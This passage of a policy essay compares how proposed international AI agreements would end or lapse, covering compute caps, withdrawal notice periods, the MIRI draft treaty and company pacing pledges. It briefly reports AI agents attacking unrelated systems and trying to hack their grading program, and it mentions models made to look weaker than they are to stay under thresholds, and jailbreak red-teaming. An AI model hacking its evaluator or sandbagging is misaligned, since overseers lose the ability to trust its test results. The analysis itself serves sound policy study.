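| None, so the cap stays unless all agree to lift it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
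| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are rough judgments. Finke's text, for instance, calls the precedent for having no condition low, while the table calls it medium.

Preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy. It covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The members could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause human extinction within, say, 25 years. But governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter or how cautious to be. The members could instead ask the council narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output.

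Practical tests are easier to run but can mislead. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council relying on the first result would have lifted the restriction too soon.

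Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could manipulate the incident count by causing an incident on purpose. One database attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors. A year with few incidents would also show only that the permitted systems were fairly safe, and would provide little evidence about the more powerful ones that developers would build next. Finke admits this, which makes the medium rating for accuracy seem too high.

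A joint global project would remove some of the competitive pressure that makes developers neglect safety, but it would still have to decide when its own work was safe. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing.

### Five years, two more, and four months' notice

Finke's recommendation combines several of these conditions. Members would cap training for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

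The idea of specifying the conditions later comes from the 1985 ozone convention, but here the restrictions would apply immediately. During the first stage, the members would also learn how the cap affected safety research.

Finke gives no reason for choosing five years or a further two. Five years may not be long for building an institution, since Intelsat's members took more than eight to replace their interim terms. But it is very long for a cap on computing power, because developers can do more with the same amount as methods improve. Two further years would help if the members were close to agreement, but probably not much if they disagreed about whether AI was dangerous at all.

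The default matters more than the exact numbers. If the members cannot agree on either the conditions or an extension, the cap ends, so a government that wants to resume development only has to refuse both. Finke ranks accuracy first, but if the members disagreed, the cap would end on a set date, an approach that scores low on accuracy.

China and NATO's 32 members make 33 parties. If each has a 99 percent chance of accepting the proposed conditions, the chance that all of them accept is

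0.99³³ ≈ 0.72.

The conditions then have a 28 percent chance of failing. If an extension has the same chance of failing and the two decisions are independent, the agreement has about an 8 percent chance of lapsing after five years. If the governments that reject the conditions also reject the extension, the chance of a lapse is 28 percent. Finke suggests that the members could reduce this risk by letting a chosen group of them decide. They could also keep the cap in force until they agreed on conditions, but some governments might then refuse to sign.

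Finke explains the four-month notice period. A country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips for a training run at the cap and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a much larger, gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time a data centre built in four months opened.

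This works only if the member detects the construction immediately. If detection took two months, the member would still be bound for two months after the data centre opened. If the data centre took twelve months to build, the member could take eight months to detect it and still be free of the agreement by the time it opened. Finke acknowledges that faster construction or better monitoring would change the answer.

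The calculation also reflects only the interests of the member that wants to leave. The others would want longer notice to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites. Since each member would probably judge for itself what counts as extraordinary, the others could rely on only four months of restraint at any time.

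Members may also dispute whether a departure is valid. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### A halt until AI is safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs of more than about 10²⁴ calculations, ban research into more efficient methods, and put all large groups of AI chips under inspection.

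Article XV begins, "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration." A party may withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country".

So far this resembles the ABM Treaty, but during those twelve months the departing country must help inspectors certify that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It has to hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the others could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

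A country could leave the agreement but would still be bound by its main restriction. Scher and colleagues say these terms go further than the earlier withdrawal clauses they readily found. They consider the terms necessary because one country's departure could start a race and superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

The terms would be easier to enforce against a small country than against the two leaders, the United States and China. If either kept its chips when it left, the other would have to consider attacking a nuclear power. The draft's commentary suggests that the two could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Without a mechanism like this, the strict exit terms would apply mainly to other countries.

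Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology.
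- A cautious global project, under international monitoring, does the development.

They leave the details open, and the article on duration contains none of these conditions. Under the draft, amendments need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an amendment to end the halt, even if nearly everyone else thought AI had become safe. As with the pause in whaling, those who wanted the halt to continue would not have to persuade the rest. Review conferences would meet every three years but could not lift the halt themselves.

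*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides power differently. A majority of a fifteen-member council can change the training threshold, but amending the main text requires every party's acceptance. This version would make the limit easier to loosen and the treaty harder to end.

### Agreements that restrict development only when needed

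*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes another approach, a conditional treaty that would let development continue until somebody found a reason to stop it. Developers whose systems exceeded a computing threshold would have to accept audits, including tests by government AI safety institutes. If the institutes found that a system posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to enforce a pause.

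The proposed provisions have no end date or withdrawal clause. An end date is less necessary than it would be for a general halt, because each pause would apply to a particular system and could end when the institutes no longer considered that system too dangerous. The institutes could also revise the computing threshold as methods improved.

Scholefield and colleagues leave unclear what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. They say that the institutes should be convinced that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, but their next sentence requires a pause if the institutes determine that it does. An institute that was unsure would meet neither condition. Institutes will often be unsure because, as Scholefield and colleagues accept, tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

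William MacAskill's proposal for a convention, published in February 2026, combines a capability threshold with a very short term. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI was about to speed up technological progress enormously. A panel of experts would use technical and economic measures to decide when that point had come. During the month, delegates would draft treaties on matters such as further AI development, new weapons and resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the United States would probably have the final say.

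A pause this short is easier to accept. A leader with a three-month lead would lose at most a third of it, and nothing if its rivals also stopped. A false alarm would also cause little delay, whereas MIRI's halt could last decades if it were started by mistake.

But a month is very little time for diplomacy. Even the Antarctic mining ban, which covered one subject, took almost a year to negotiate. MacAskill hopes that AI systems will help the delegates and that experts will do much of the drafting beforehand. The month could also be extended. Otherwise, development would resume whether or not the treaties were ready, and any finished treaties would need their own rules on duration.

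### Dates, safety findings and capability thresholds

The proposals also differ in what happens when governments disagree:

| Proposal | What ends the restriction | Who decides | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Agreed conditions, or a date after five or seven years | All the members, or a chosen group | The cap ends |
| Scher and colleagues | A judgment that development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | The United States and China at first | The halt continues |
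| Scholefield and colleagues | A finding that the system no longer poses an unacceptable risk | Government safety institutes | The provisions do not say |
| MacAskill | The end of the month | Mainly the United States | Development resumes |

A fixed date is by far the easiest of these ending conditions to verify. Nobody can bring it forward or dispute that it has arrived, but its arrival doesn't show how dangerous the technology is. Developers can also prepare for it, as navies did before the Washington Naval Treaty ended.

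A safety finding is supposed to reflect the actual danger, so it is more useful if the experts are right, but it is also easier to manipulate. Companies with money at stake will try to pass whatever test the experts choose, and governments can appoint experts who share their views. Someone who wants the restriction to stay can keep asking for more evidence.

AI systems may also interfere with the test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them. Before relying on a system's test results to lift a restriction, experts would need to be confident that the system had not done something similar.

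A capability threshold avoids some of these arguments because it depends on what a system can do, not on whether it is safe. Finke thinks that limits on dangerous abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help, might need no relaxation conditions. Developers could build anything that stayed below the limits. But nobody has a measure of capability that stays reliable when a developer wants a particular result. A company that would face restrictions above a certain score has a reason to make its system look weaker than it is.

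Tests of dangerous abilities are also better at clearing weak systems than at identifying dangerous ones. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a system that cannot answer hard questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. A system that can answer them might still be of little help, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. As systems improve, more of them will be able to answer such questions and their danger will be uncertain, so applying a threshold will increasingly require the kind of judgment it was meant to avoid.

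Computing power is much easier to measure than capability. Training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors can find them. But the parties have to keep revising the limit on computing power as methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions that range from once a year to every couple of months.

### When five years is too long

Every time period in these proposals is based on an assumption about how fast AI will change, and that assumption could be badly wrong if AI systems do much of the research. If progress became ten times faster, Finke's five-year term would cover fifty years of progress at the old rate, and a two-year extension would add another twenty. MIRI's three-year interval between review conferences would cover thirty years of progress, and even four months' notice would cover more than three.

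At that speed, a term would have to last six months to span only five years of progress, which is less time than governments usually need to negotiate an agreement, let alone ratify one.

Negotiators would not know the speed in advance either. If research kept to its old pace for three years and then sped up tenfold, a five-year term would span 23 years of progress. If the speed doubled every year, starting from the old pace, it would span

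1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 years.

Better methods could greatly weaken a cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations would after about four years achieve what takes 10²⁶ today, the threshold above which Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs. If methods improved ten times faster, reaching that point would take about five months.

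This is why MIRI's draft also bans the research. Finke's cap does not restrict research, so the calendar problem is more serious under it. A cap might slow research somewhat, since developers need computing power to test new ideas. Ten times as much research work would also probably not produce ten times as much progress. But the problem is already real. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors.

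A five-year restriction could also last longer than necessary. If AI systems did ten years of safety research in one, the experts might be ready to lift the restriction well before it expired. Scher and colleagues think relying on AI systems for this research might work but call it "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy enough to try.

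MacAskill's idea of measuring a law's term in computation would help only partly, because total computation does not reflect improvements in methods. The parties could instead meet whenever a stated measure of progress changed by a set amount, but agreeing on that measure would be difficult, as it is for capability thresholds.

### What the companies have promised

AI companies have moved faster than governments, at least in their public statements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that they did so after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. It adds that the companies' proposals depend on cooperation between rivals and, to some extent, on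 government regulation.

Amodei's plan has three steps, none of which has an end date. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

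On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

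An end date would make little difference to a promise that a company can drop at any time. It matters more who decides that the slowdown is over. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving such decisions to the industry and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leading company risks little by slowing down while its rivals do the same, but it may change its mind once one of them catches up.

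In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that legislation include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Unlike a halt, a speed limit does not need an end date, because development continues under it, but legislators would have to decide how to measure speed.

OpenAI suggested a way to do this on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want developers to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. In effect, this is a chain of relaxation conditions, in which developers must stop at each capability threshold until a safety finding allows them to continue.

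OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to a model and a fixed set of texts can calculate it.

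Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This could make a model far more capable without making it much better at predicting text, so the model might become more dangerous while staying under the limit.

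The naval treaties had a similar weakness, since they limited battleships and navies built cruisers instead. Several measures together would be harder to evade. The two companies are now arguing about how to measure a limit, a question they would have to settle before any agreement could work.

### The United States and China

Diplomacy between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), he gave no details, while in China's account the two countries should keep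 AI "always under human control".

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, so there is no text that could contain a duration clause. The two governments could start with modest steps in the dialogue, and MIRI's plan also begins with building confidence and sharing information.

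One obstacle is that the two sides may want an agreement to preserve different things. Amodei hopes that a slowdown will not sacrifice the American lead, and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not accept permanent second place. If Salib is right, a slowdown that locked in the American lead would fail for much the same reason as the naval ratio that Japan eventually rejected.

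An equal cap on training would be easier for China to accept, because it would stop the United States at the cap and let China catch up. For the same reason, it would be less attractive to the United States. A fixed term might make an unequal agreement easier for China to accept. China might tolerate a temporary disadvantage, as Europe did with Intelsat, if the agreement did not prevent it from catching up in the meantime.

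An AI agreement with an expiry date works best when the United States and China are each optimistic about their own future. The United States would have little reason to accept an expiry date if it expected to lose its lead in AI by the time the agreement ended, and China would have little to gain by waiting if the United States expected that lead to grow.

### Doubts about agreeing in advance

Sceptics, including the policy analyst Anton Leicht, doubt the value of any agreement made in advance. The record of past treaties partly supports them. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which concluded that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Trade and finance treaties did better, as did treaties with enforcement mechanisms. An AI agreement, however, would mainly concern security, and Finke's version relies on reputation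 for enforcement.

Other researchers think the negotiations would take too long. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to rely instead on standards, declarations and the many international bodies that already deal with AI. These are easier to change than a treaty and let different countries join different parts, but they would do little to restrain a government determined to win.

MacAskill considers the objection that promising in advance to hold his convention would make no difference, because leaders who see that AI is about to transform the world will negotiate anyway, and leaders who don't will ignore the promise. He answers that leaders' views can change, and that a planned convention would give researchers and officials a reason to prepare. This is persuasive about preparation, but it does not show that the United States would pause. He concedes that the leading country might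 see little reason to pause, and that it could soon be powerful enough to disregard whatever the delegates agreed.

Governments that wait may lose some of the choices they have now. Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips will spread and that states may build secret data centres, making it harder for inspectors to find them all. Once developers have trained a dangerous system, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would require more intrusive inspections than enforcing a limit on training.
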